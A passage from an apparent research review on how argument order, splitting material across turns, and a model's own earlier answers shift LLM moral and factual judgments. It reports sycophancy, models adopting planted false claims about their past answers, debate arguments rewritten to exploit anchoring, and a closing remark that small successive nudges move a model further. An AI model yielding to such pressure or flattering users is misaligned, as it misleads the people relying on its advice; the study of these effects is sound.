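The order effect was larger when Tennant and colleagues compared ratings after the models had heard both arguments but before the extra remark. In the dilemmas for AI agents, the factor for two messages was between 2.9 and 3.8 for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro. In the everyday dilemmas it was about 2. For Claude it was about 1.5 in both sets, which was not significant in this smaller sample. The recency effect may therefore fade as the conversation continues. Part of the difference could also be statistical, because the extra remarks pushed some verdicts up and others down, and this added variation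 would make a constant effect look smaller in the final ratings.

### Why the later argument might count for more

Sycophancy is one possible explanation for the recency effect, since a user may seem to favour whichever argument they give last. The last column of the table helps to test this. For the Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro, reversing the order of the arguments across two messages had roughly the same effect as reversing the user's stated opinion, so sycophancy could explain why they favoured the later argument. It is a poor explanation for Claude Opus 4.6, which also favoured the later argument but showed no detectable response to an outright statement of opinion. The comparison is imperfect because the user stated the opinion early in the conversation, and a hint just before the final question might have more influence.

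Models can read a motive into an argument. In the resort conversation, Claude writes that the guest's mention of the holiday "suggests you're looking for permission to do nothing", and uses that reading as a reason to push back. A better test would have the user report both arguments as other people's opinions. Shapira and colleagues varied the speaker in this way with factual claims, and it would be easy to do the same with a moral dilemma.

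The two versions also differ because, in the two-message version, the model gives advice before it hears the second side. Sticking to that advice would produce primacy, so the commitment effect cannot explain the recency and may have reduced it. But the reply could also help the later argument. In the resort example, Claude had already dismissed the holiday as a weak reason before it heard the other side, so only the second consideration remained to be dealt with.

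Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, use a method that could separate these influences. They replace the model's earlier replies in a finished conversation with the word "Acknowledged" and have the model answer the user's final message again. If recency persisted in moral conversations after this change, the content of the intermediate reply could not be its cause. Tennant and colleagues' experiment has no such condition.

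A third explanation, which doesn't depend on sycophancy or an influential reply, is that a language model adjusts its belief once per message. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency when the weight is constant, so arguments in two separate messages would produce recency, while two arguments in the same message would count as a single adjustment. This matches the pattern in the table but doesn't explain why a language model would adjust once per message.

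### How much of the effect is noise?

The appendix doesn't report how much Tennant and colleagues' results would vary if their single runs at temperature 0 were repeated, and newer evidence suggests that this setting prevents such variation less well than one might expect. Li and colleagues took 60 conversations about factual and technical tasks and replaced one earlier reply in each, choosing the replacement that had changed the final score most. They then repeated the change twice at temperature 0. In 17 conversations, the three runs disagreed on whether the replacement raised the score, lowered it or left it alone. Results chosen for being extreme tend to shrink on repetition, so ordinary conversations are probably steadier. Even so, variation between runs could account for a substantial part of a flip rate of 13 to 22%.

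The average recency effect is much less vulnerable to random variation, which should push about as many verdicts towards the earlier argument as towards the later one. The estimates for two messages are about eight to ten times their standard errors. Those standard errors are probably too small, because many of the 12,000 conversations per model share an opening and so are not independent, but the margin is wide. Grading errors are also an unlikely cause, since the judge model was given the scenario, the proposed action and the reply it was rating, but not the order of the arguments.

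There is therefore good evidence that these four models favoured the later of two arguments when the arguments came in separate messages. It is less certain how often an individual user would get different advice because of the order. All four models predate the leading systems of late 2026, and the conversations contained at most five user messages.

### Dividing the same material into turns

The order effect appeared only when the arguments came separately, so the effect of separation itself matters. The best-known evidence on this comes from factual and technical tasks. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They split each instruction into pieces, and another model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per message.

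In one of their problems, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will take him to be ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

Dividing the instructions across several messages reduced performance by 39% on average. Models given the same pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance dropped with as few as two messages, the number Tennant and colleagues used for their two arguments.

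Laban and Hayashi attribute the drop partly to premature answers. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a solution and then relied on it too heavily as new information arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, a mixture of primacy and recency.

Performance fell mostly because the models became less reliable. Their best scores on a task, measured over repeated runs, fell by 16% on average, but the gap between their best and worst scores more than doubled. At temperature 0, dividing the instruction widened this gap for GPT-4o from about 3 points to about 30. A single-token difference early in a long conversation can change the rest of it. This is another reason to expect more noise in Tennant and colleagues' two-message conversations than in their one-message ones.

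GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a document about as well when the sentences arrived in batches as when they arrived all at once, probably because they could translate each batch without revising the rest. Moral advice is harder to divide this way, since one new consideration can change the whole recommendation. It also differs from the snowball problem, which has no correct answer until the last piece arrives. A person who has heard only one side of a dilemma can still give sensible provisional advice. Laban and Hayashi studied only tasks with analytical solutions, so their percentages should not be applied to moral questions.

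Newer models still show the drop. Li and colleagues used the same six kinds of task and scored performance from 0 to 1. Dividing the instructions lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduces a drop of at least 31% in models without special training for such conversations. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the drop also occurs in systems that look up documents before answering, partly because fragments of a question retrieve different documents from the complete question.

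The models' own replies explain only some of the loss. When Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average drop. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 on coding, where earlier replies may contain useful work. If moral conversations behave similarly, removing the model's intermediate advice would change some verdicts but might not remove the recency effect.

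### Medical options offered one at a time

A medical experiment comes closer to a conversation in which a user raises one alternative after another. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models multiple-choice questions from two exam datasets and one set of published clinical cases. In one format, the model saw all the options together. In the other, which the researchers call "stick-or-switch", it first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. Each later message offered another wrong answer, without any argument for it, and asked whether the model would stick to its original answer or switch. The conversation ended once the model chose a wrong answer.

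GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, lost only 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy in the divided format, depending on the question set. GPT-4o lost 5.5 to 16.8 points, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 17 to 29. In the divided format, a model can make a mistake at any step and can't correct it later, so small risks add up. A model with a 5% chance of switching wrongly at each of four steps would fail about 19% of the time.

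The largest losses, of 48 to 64 points for Qwen3 32B, probably have a different cause. By the end, this model still gave the correct answer on about 6% of the questions in one set and 13% in each of the other two. These figures are close to the chances of winning four coin tosses in a row (6.25%) and three in a row (12.5%). Two smaller Qwen3 models produced nearly identical figures. These models seem to have chosen almost at random at every step. If so, we can learn little about persuasion from their losses.

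Guo and colleagues also removed the correct answer, so that the right response was "None of the Above". GPT-5.2 held this position less often, keeping it through every suggestion on 69.5% of the questions in one set and about 49% in the other two. They report that this was 21 to 35 points worse than when the model saw all the options at once. But their appendix lists identical one-message figures for this test and the accuracy test, which suggests an error in the comparison.

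A shorter test examined whether models changed their answers for good reason. After a model had correctly answered "None of the Above", the next message offered either the correct diagnosis or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 accepted the correct diagnosis 89 to 93% of the time and a wrong one 4 to 21% of the time. GPT-4o accepted the correct diagnosis about as often, but accepted a wrong one 15 to 53% of the time. How often a model changes its answer is therefore a poor measure of fault by itself, and it is more useful to compare justified with unjustified changes.

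In a related clinical test, *ROUNDS* (2026) gave models a fixed sequence of medical findings, followed by other people's opinions. The models sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the opinions, although they had received no new clinical evidence.

GPT-5.2's results suggest that a late suggestion has less influence on a model that already holds a clearly correct answer than on one that has rejected every option offered. A close moral dilemma may leave a model similarly easy to influence, because neither option is clearly better. This is a conjecture, and results on medical questions cannot settle it. The experiments also do not measure an order effect, because the correct answer in the accuracy test always appeared in the first message.

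### Political arguments and speaking order

Tests with political questions again lack an answer key. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four models 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz about political views. An argument for or against each statement came either with the question or after the model's first answer. The models, including Llama 3.2 and Mistral, were small or are now old.

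Answering first did not consistently make the models less responsive to an argument. Kaur scored positions from −2 to 2. For Cohere's Command R, the average position after a supporting argument was 1.4 points higher than after an opposing one when the argument came with the question, and 1.8 points higher when it came after the model's first answer. For Llama 3.2, the gap grew from 0.5 to 1.0, and for Mistral it shrank from 1.4 to 1.0. The experiment shows that these models' positions could change a lot after a first answer, but it cannot show whether the order of two arguments matters, because each conversation contained only one.

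Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tested all six speaking orders in debates between three copies of a small model, usually Llama 3.2. The copies were told to speak as a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated affiliation. They made opening statements, argued for ten rounds and then summed up. Another small model rated their attitudes from 1 to 7 after each round. The researchers found that speaking order significantly affected average attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence.

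Early in the debate, the effect was closer to primacy. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three debaters tended to express more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. These differences had mostly disappeared by the closing statements.

This result does not contradict the recency effect that Tennant and colleagues found, because changing the order did different things in the two experiments. In the moral dilemmas, each argument appeared once, so one was always more recent than the other. In the debates, everyone spoke in every round, so changing the order moved each contribution by only a turn or two and left every debater many chances to reply. The first speaker did have one clear advantage, because the others read that speaker's opening statement before writing their own.

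## When the first item counts for more than the last

In Tennant and colleagues' moral dilemmas, models favoured the later of two arguments when the arguments came in separate messages, and on average favoured neither when they came in the same message. In other experiments, the first item has the advantage. Which item has the advantage depends on when the model has to answer, whether the items are options or evidence, and whether the experimenter fixes the items in advance or the participants write them during the conversation.

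### Answering along the way or only at the end

Psychologists who study order effects ask people for their opinion either after each piece of evidence or only once, after all of it. Hogarth and Einhorn, who devised the belief-adjustment model, reviewed experiments of both kinds. People who answered after every item usually gave more weight to later items (recency), while people who answered once, after a short series of simple items, often gave more weight to earlier ones (primacy).

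Their explanation is that someone who answers only at the end takes the first item as a starting point and then makes one adjustment for the rest. Suppose that one argument supports 100, another supports 0, and each adjustment moves a person 40% of the way to the new argument's value. A person who hears the argument for 100 first starts at 100 and ends at 60. In the opposite order they start at 0 and end at 40. Both times they end nearer to the earlier argument. A person who starts at a neutral 50 and adjusts after each argument ends nearer to the later one, at 42 if the argument for 100 comes first and at 58 if it comes second.

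In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether timing has the same effect on language models. They found that many models have biases in the opposite direction from people's, and that these biases are stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

If people follow the pattern that Hogarth and Einhorn described, a model with the opposite pattern would show primacy when it answers after every item and recency when it answers once. This is hard to reconcile with Tennant and colleagues' results, since their models replied to the first argument and then favoured the second. The kind of reply may explain the difference. A model that has written down a number can easily stay close to it, which would strengthen the commitment effect and so favour early items. Tennant and colleagues' models gave open-ended advice, sometimes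 with a request for more details, and such advice is easier to revise. These two experiments don't settle whether this explanation is right, but an experimenter could test it by asking for a rating in one version of the dilemmas and for advice in another.

### Options in a list

Many experiments on order vary the order of the options a model chooses between, not the order of the evidence or arguments about them. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small, now old models to pick the stronger of two job candidates from their résumés or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. They sorted the résumés and colours into four tiers of quality, compared items within a tier, and showed every pair in both orders.

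GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B all tended to choose the first option when the items came from the best tier and the second when they came from the worst. They switched at different tiers. Among the colours, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first option only in the top tier, GPT-4o-mini in the top two and Llama 3 8B in the top three.

This reversal could occur if a model always gives more weight to what it reads first, whether good or bad. The first of two attractive colours would then seem more attractive, and the first of two ugly colours would seem uglier. A fixed preference for one position could not produce the reversal. If both ends of a list get more weight than the middle, a model choosing among three options should pick an end when the options are good and the middle when they are bad.

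Some of the results for three colours fit this idea. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle colour in the second-worst tier, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time in the worst tier. Llama 3 8B chose the first and last colours equally often, and never the middle one, in the second-best tier. The explanation is a conjecture, but it could be tested by asking for the worst option instead of the best. If it is right, the preferred position should reverse.

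Option order does little harm if a model uses it only to break ties. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which order overrides a real preference. In their example, a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0 it picks the first option in both orders, so it appears to have no preference even though it values B more. The preference shows up when the model's valuation of the first option varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction. It then picks A 62.5% of the time when A comes first, and B 87.5% of the time when B comes first.

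The real models behaved much like this one. In all twelve combinations of model and colour tier, they chose the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparisons at temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, which the effect of order had hidden at temperature 0.

Somewhat newer models' judgments also depend on option order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs of candidates in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict by choosing the same slot both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. Random guessing would produce a rate of about 50%, so DeepSeek-V3.1's rate could reflect a preference for one position, guessing, or both.

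### Option order in moral questions

A yes-or-no question about a moral dilemma also has an option order, because one word has to come first in the instructions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much this order affects the answers of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most of them at several levels of reasoning. The study used established dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others.

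Huang asked in separate conversations whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers. One that says no to both questions may be drawn to the word "no" itself or to the place where the word appears. To separate these, Huang printed the options in both orders. Let d₁ be the model's pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first, and d₂ the same pull when "no" comes first. Swapping the options leaves the effect of the word unchanged but reverses the effect of position, so:

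effect of the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

effect of position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

Each figure can range from −1 to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, the sum of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for position. This model leaned strongly towards "no" and more weakly towards whichever option came last. The same two effects imply that d₂ was −0.49, so testing only one order would have misjudged the bias towards "no" by 0.21.

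The two Gemini models tended to choose the first option, while every Claude configuration with a sizable position effect tended to choose the last. But the direction could reverse within the same model when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with other labels, such as A and B. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, showed position effects in opposite directions in the two formats. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed only small effects of any kind.

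Reversing the options does not remove every format bias. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias toward the word "yes", but it had a strong bias toward giving an affirmative verdict (0.42), whatever labels Huang used. These results show that a moral verdict can change with the layout of the question, but not how the models would weigh arguments for and against, because none of the conversations contained arguments.

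### Evidence in different places

Evidence differs from options because the model has to combine the items instead of choosing one. In a factual test, Igoe and colleagues moved one strong biological result through a list of ten. They found no order effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, a slight recency effect in Claude Opus 5 and a primacy effect in Qwen3.

In two pairs of models that differed only in whether they wrote out their reasoning before answering, reasoning shifted the balance towards later evidence. In a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained to make forecasts, reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by 0.45 decibans (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.54), turning slight primacy (0.18) into slight recency (0.27). The evidence from the original Qwen3 is weaker, because the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.01 to 0.96.

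Primacy was strongest in another trained version of Qwen3, which wrote no text and instead used a small added component to compute the probability directly from the network's internal state at the last token. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both ran at high reasoning effort, so their lack of primacy may come partly from the reasoning and not just from better training. Determining how much would require testing the same two models answering immediately, without reasoning first.

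### Who speaks first

When several models talk to each other, an early speaker can gain an advantage by influencing what the others write. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied this in *When Order Matters*, using factual and reasoning questions. Three models discussed a multiple-choice question for four rounds and then chose an answer by majority vote. Two were copies of a weaker model, such as GPT-4o-mini or Llama 4 Scout, and the third was a stronger model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash.

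The researchers measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when asked alone and the debate ended with one of those two answers. The strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time when the strong model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. This effect of speaking order persisted through four rounds to the final vote, whereas in Bandaru and colleagues' political debates it had mostly faded by the end. Overall accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% with the strong model first to 66.4% with it last.

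Besides the disadvantage of its position, a strong model that speaks last may face two weak models that already agree, because the second has read the first one's answer. If the strong model speaks first, both weak models read its answer before giving their own. The further the strong model was ahead of the weak ones in ability, the less influence it lost by speaking last.

Xu and colleagues contrast the primacy they found in a live exchange with the recency found in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In that experiment, models wrote their viewpoints independently, and the researchers varied only the positions of those viewpoints in the text the debaters read. The later viewpoints had more influence. The first speaker's advantage in a live exchange therefore probably comes from its influence on the replies, not from the position of its words in the context. Strictly, this is path dependence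 rather than an order effect, because the two speaking orders lead to different messages.

To restore the strong model's influence, Xu and colleagues prompted it to be less agreeable. Its answer then won 68.4% of disagreements when it spoke last, recovering a little under half of its lost influence. Accuracy rose to 68.1%, almost the level reached when the strong model spoke first. Also prompting the weak models to be more agreeable raised the strong model's share of wins to 71.4% but lowered accuracy to 67.2%. The strong model alone was right only 62.3% of the time, so the weaker models evidently improved accuracy.

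The remedy works because the stubborn debater is usually right. On a contested moral question, the same prompt would move the outcome towards one debater's view, with no answer key for checking whether this was an improvement.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human judges rather than language models. They had 369 people read debates that language models wrote about detective stories and then name the culprit. The same side always spoke first within each story, so a lead for that side could come from its position or from a stronger case. The researchers also rewrote some arguments to exploit *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first information received. This moved verdicts an estimated 9.2 percentage points towards the rewritten side, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 20.4, so the true effect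 could be zero.

### How a transformer treats early and late text

Some researchers trace primacy and recency to the design of the network. Most current language models are *transformers*, which represent each token as a list of numbers and revise that list in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention* updates a token's list with information from other tokens, using weights that add up to one. A *causal mask* blocks information from later tokens, because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The first argument can therefore affect how the model processes the second, but not the other way around.

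Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how this asymmetry builds up over many layers. In a simplified example, three tokens stand for the first argument, the second argument and the final question, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it.

In the first layer, the question's token takes a third of its information from each of the three tokens. It does the same in the second layer, but by then the second argument's token is half first argument, and the question's own token is one-third first argument. The first argument's total share is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%.

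| Layers | Share from first argument | Share from second argument | Share from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

With more layers, the first token's share approaches 100%. Wu and colleagues prove that this also happens when attention is uneven, provided the network's weights stay within certain bounds. It happens because the function that computes attention never sets a permitted connection to exactly zero, so information from the first token keeps spreading.

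The first row of the table shows that a causal mask has no such effect in a single layer. This may be why Chlon and colleagues' small networks were unaffected by order when they had no positional encoding, while Wu and colleagues' two-layer network, which also had none, learned a bias towards the first position.

Positional encodings can pull in the opposite direction. One scheme lowers the attention score by a fixed amount, m, for every token of distance, so that nearby text counts for more within each layer. Over t layers this competes with the build-up from the causal mask. Wu and colleagues calculate that influence is greatest at a distance of about

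x* = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens before the current one. With 32 layers and m = 0.1, this is about 300 tokens. In a conversation shorter than that, earlier text has more influence than later text. In a much longer one, the opening loses its advantage and the most influential text lies nearer the end. Adding layers moves the peak further back, while a stronger penalty for distance moves it forward. A widely used alternative, rotary positional encoding, involves the same trade-off with a weaker preference for nearby text.

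Position bias also depends on the training data. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find an item in a sequence and report its label. Even when the item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. When the item was always first or last during training, networks with positional encodings became more accurate when it was at either end than in the middle. A causal network without positional encodings learned only the bias towards the beginning. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer's AI assistant that is more likely to find a phrase on the first or last pages of a 30-page affidavit than in the middle.

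Experiments on other kinds of network suggest that primacy comes from reading in one direction. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that, among networks trained to recall lists, a recurrent network that produced its output one item at a time showed strong primacy, while T5, a transformer that can read its input in both directions, showed none. The paper also links recency to training that often requires recent information. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) finds both effects in Mamba, which has no attention mechanism of this kind. Recency arises because Mamba's record of earlier tokens fades exponentially, and a small group of internal channels supports primacy.

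The balance also differs between models and between inputs. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested models on a repeated token separated by random ones, to rule out effects of meaning, and found that the preference for early or late positions still varied between models. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, note that studies of long inputs have not consistently reproduced the advantage of the beginning and end. They find that the biases change as the input fills the available context.

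### A claim that primacy is inevitable

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) claim to prove that any model with a causal mask must show primacy. For each position, they add up the attention it receives from itself and all later positions. If attention is uniform, the first position has the largest total. In a network with L layers and n tokens, its lead over the last position is about L × ln(n).

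Their first lemma extends this to uneven attention and states that every position has a larger total than the next. This claim does not follow from their assumptions. The proof cancels the attention that later tokens pay to two earlier positions by treating the two amounts as equal. If every token after the first gives nearly all its attention to the second position, that position has a larger total than the first, even with the causal mask in place.

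The main theorem assumes that a model's output depends on position as well as content, and concludes that reordering some input will change the output, which is little more than the assumption restated. Wu, Guo and Yiu also define primacy by the absolute size of the change, so a model that always favoured the last item would satisfy the definition. The theorem therefore cannot show whether earlier or later items have more influence.

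Their experiments are better evidence of primacy, though only for older models and factual estimates. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, eight-sentence texts in which one sentence contained an irrelevant number. The models then estimated a quantity such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica. The irrelevant number influenced the estimate more when it came earlier. In a parallel experiment with 289 people, the number also had more influence when it came before the background information than after it.

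### From tokens to arguments

Token position can explain why order affects a language model's answer. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* provides direct evidence. Its method lets the documents in a prompt attend to each other in both directions, and arranges them by the model's attention values instead of the order in which the user supplied them. The output then no longer depends on the order of the documents, and the model needs no retraining. Order therefore affects the answer through the causal mask and positional encodings.

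The build-up of attention towards early tokens does not determine which argument benefits. If it controlled moral verdicts, models should favour the first of two arguments in a single message, where the model writes nothing between them. Tennant and colleagues found no average order effect in that setting in any of four models. The position that models favoured depended on the quality of the options in Yin and colleagues' study and on the labels in Huang's. Content and format can evidently outweigh any general preference the models' design creates.

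The first token in a conversation is also rarely part of an argument, because chat software usually places formatting tokens and the developer's instructions before the user's message. Researchers have found that models often give the first token a great deal of attention whatever it means, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. Wu and colleagues' result about the first token fits that pattern well. It implies much less about two arguments that both come a few hundred tokens later, although the same build-up should still slightly favour the earlier one.

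In addition, most tests of the theory measure whether a model can find a piece of information, whereas a moral dilemma requires it to weigh considerations. In Tennant and colleagues' conversation about the resort, Claude Opus 4.6 could easily find both considerations, since each was short and it had replied to both. The outcome depended on how strong it judged each one to be. A theory of attention might eventually explain such judgments, but it would have to explain how the network represents the strength of a reason, which position alone cannot do.

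Reasoning makes the arguments' original positions matter even less. A model that reasons before answering can restate the arguments in any order, and its restatements appear closer to its answer than the user's messages do. This might explain why reasoning weakened primacy in Igoe and colleagues' test, though they did not examine whether models that discussed the evidence in a different order reached different estimates.

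The limits are clearest when the arguments arrive in separate messages, because swapping their order also changes the model's reply to the first argument.

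## How a model's own earlier answers hold its position

Suppose a user has told a model only that the dollar store can supply the charity event, and the model advises buying there. When the user then mentions the sweatshops, the model's earlier advice is part of the context for its next reply. There is a commitment effect if that advice makes the model more likely to keep recommending the purchase.

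A model may repeat its advice because its earlier answer influences it, or because it reaches the same conclusion afresh each time. To tell which, a researcher has to keep the arguments the same and change only the record of the earlier answer, for example by hiding it or crediting it to someone else.

A model's own earlier answer is also weak evidence about the question. It came from the same weights and much the same text, so it adds little independent information. An earlier reply is more useful when it contains work the model would otherwise have to repeat, such as a calculation.

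### Showing or hiding the first answer

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google Research and University College London made this comparison with factual questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt repeated the question and added advice attributed to another language model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed, disagreed or withheld its answer. Half of the second prompts showed the tested model's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx".

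Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When an adviser disagreed with it, it changed visible answers in 39.2% of cases and hidden ones in 85.0%. When the adviser withheld its own answer, the model never changed an answer it could see. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both older models, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

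When the model's first answer was hidden, some of the changes in its answers were noise, because it had to choose again at temperature 1. But seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in that choice by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues ran further experiments to narrow down the cause. To check whether the model was merely copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still using the question. They also invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, to test whether the model relied more on text in its context than on knowledge stored in its weights. The effect was about as large as before.

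The effect disappeared when the prompt said that the first answer came from a different language model. Gemma 3 12B then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, and the difference was not significant. The effect therefore depended on the context presenting the answer as the model's own. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reports a related result for the confidence that models state in words.

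### Planted answers to moral dilemmas

A moral question has no factual answer to look up, so a model might depend more on its earlier answer. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* with 78 dilemmas. One asks whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a hospital bed first in a pandemic. Eight models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second). Wang and Koch recorded the probability of each number, except for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they estimated it from 20 repeated answers.

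Wang and Koch then presented the same dilemma with an extra line, such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3". The number was always a position the model had not preferred, and other versions of the line attributed it to the user or another AI assistant. They counted the planted position as adopted if it became more probable than the model's original favourite. The first three columns of figures show how often the model adopted the planted position, and the last shows how many adopted positions survived a counterargument.

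| Model | Credited to the model itself | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI | Survived a counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 47% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 42% |
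| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 27% |

All eight models adopted a position more often when the prompt attributed it to them than when it attributed it to another AI. The difference between these two rates is the best measure of commitment here, because merely mentioning a number can make a model more likely to choose it. The difference was 74 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-5.4. Sycophancy doesn't explain the pattern, since no model adopted an answer attributed to the user more often than one attributed to itself.

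Wang and Koch call the first three models in the table older and the other five newer. That division is loose, because Phi-4 came out well before DeepSeek-V3.2. Still, several recent models resisted a false claim about their past answers much better than GPT-4o did.

This resistance did not extend to other kinds of prompt. In another version, the extra line asked the model to consider the planted position and evaluate it carefully. GPT-5.4 adopted the position in 85% of these cases, and the other four models in the newer group did so in 53 to 97%. Although the line didn't ask for agreement, the models may have read it as a hint about which number to give, which would be a different weakness from commitment.

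To find out which words mattered, Wang and Koch repeated the test on 20 dilemmas with four models, leaving out "your", "Note that" or both. When they pooled the models' results, leaving out "your" significantly reduced adoption but leaving out "Note that" did not, so they attribute the effect to "your".

The conclusion does not hold for every model. It fits Qwen-3.7-Max, whose adoption rates were 32.5% with the full wording, 35.8% with "your" alone and 10.0% with neither. GPT-4o's rate was high only when both parts were present, falling from 80.6% to 24.2% without "Note that" and to 13.3% without "your". This large drop had little effect on the pooled comparison because GPT-4o had only 31 trials with the full wording, compared with 120 for each of the other models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded similarly to all four wordings.

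Planting an answer that the model did not originally prefer rules out prior preference as the reason the model returns to it. But the planted answer appears as a line in the user's message, without any reasoning. A real earlier answer would appear in the model's own turn, often with reasons, so its effect on later answers could be stronger or weaker.

### Whether an adopted position survives an objection

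For every adopted position, Wang and Koch sent a further prompt with an argument for the model's original preference. Seven of the eight models kept 26 to 47% of their adopted positions, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. The seven models therefore abandoned most of their adopted positions, although Wang and Koch write in their discussion section that the counterargument succeeded in "only a minority of cases".

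The answers that survived correction are weak evidence that a model defends a position because it has adopted it. The correction came in a separate call that repeated the line about the planted answer but left out the reply in which the model had adopted it. The model was therefore weighing only a false claim about its past against an argument. In a real conversation, the model would also see its own justification, which might make the position harder to change, but the user would not normally repeat the planted answer just before arguing against it.

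Whether a position survived hardly depended on how the prompt had introduced it. In GPT-4o, about 24% of adopted positions survived, whether the prompt credited them to the model, the user or another AI. Wang and Koch infer that different processes lead a model to adopt a position and to keep it.

Selection could produce the same result by hiding a real effect of ownership on whether a position survives an objection. GPT-4o adopted nearly every position that the prompt called its own, but only 17% of those credited to another AI. The positions in that 17% were probably ones it was more likely to choose anyway, and they should also survive objections more often.

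### Small steps and large ones

In another study, Wang and Koch restated the model's real answer and added a short argument for a different point on the scale. Most models closed a smaller share of the gap between the two positions when the gap was larger. GPT-5.4 closed 47% of a gap of one or two points, but only 13% of a gap of at least four points. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 46% and 12%. The two exceptions were Qwen-2.5, which closed about the same share at all distances, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which closed a larger share when the gap was large.

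A user might therefore move a model further with several small steps than with one large one. At GPT-5.4's rates, an argument for a position two points away shifts the average answer by about 0.9 points, while one for a position six points away shifts it by about 0.8. If each shift became the model's new recorded answer, four small steps would add up to nearly four points, enough to move from one end of the scale past the middle. Commitment would hinder the user at first but help later, because the model would tend to keep each new answer.

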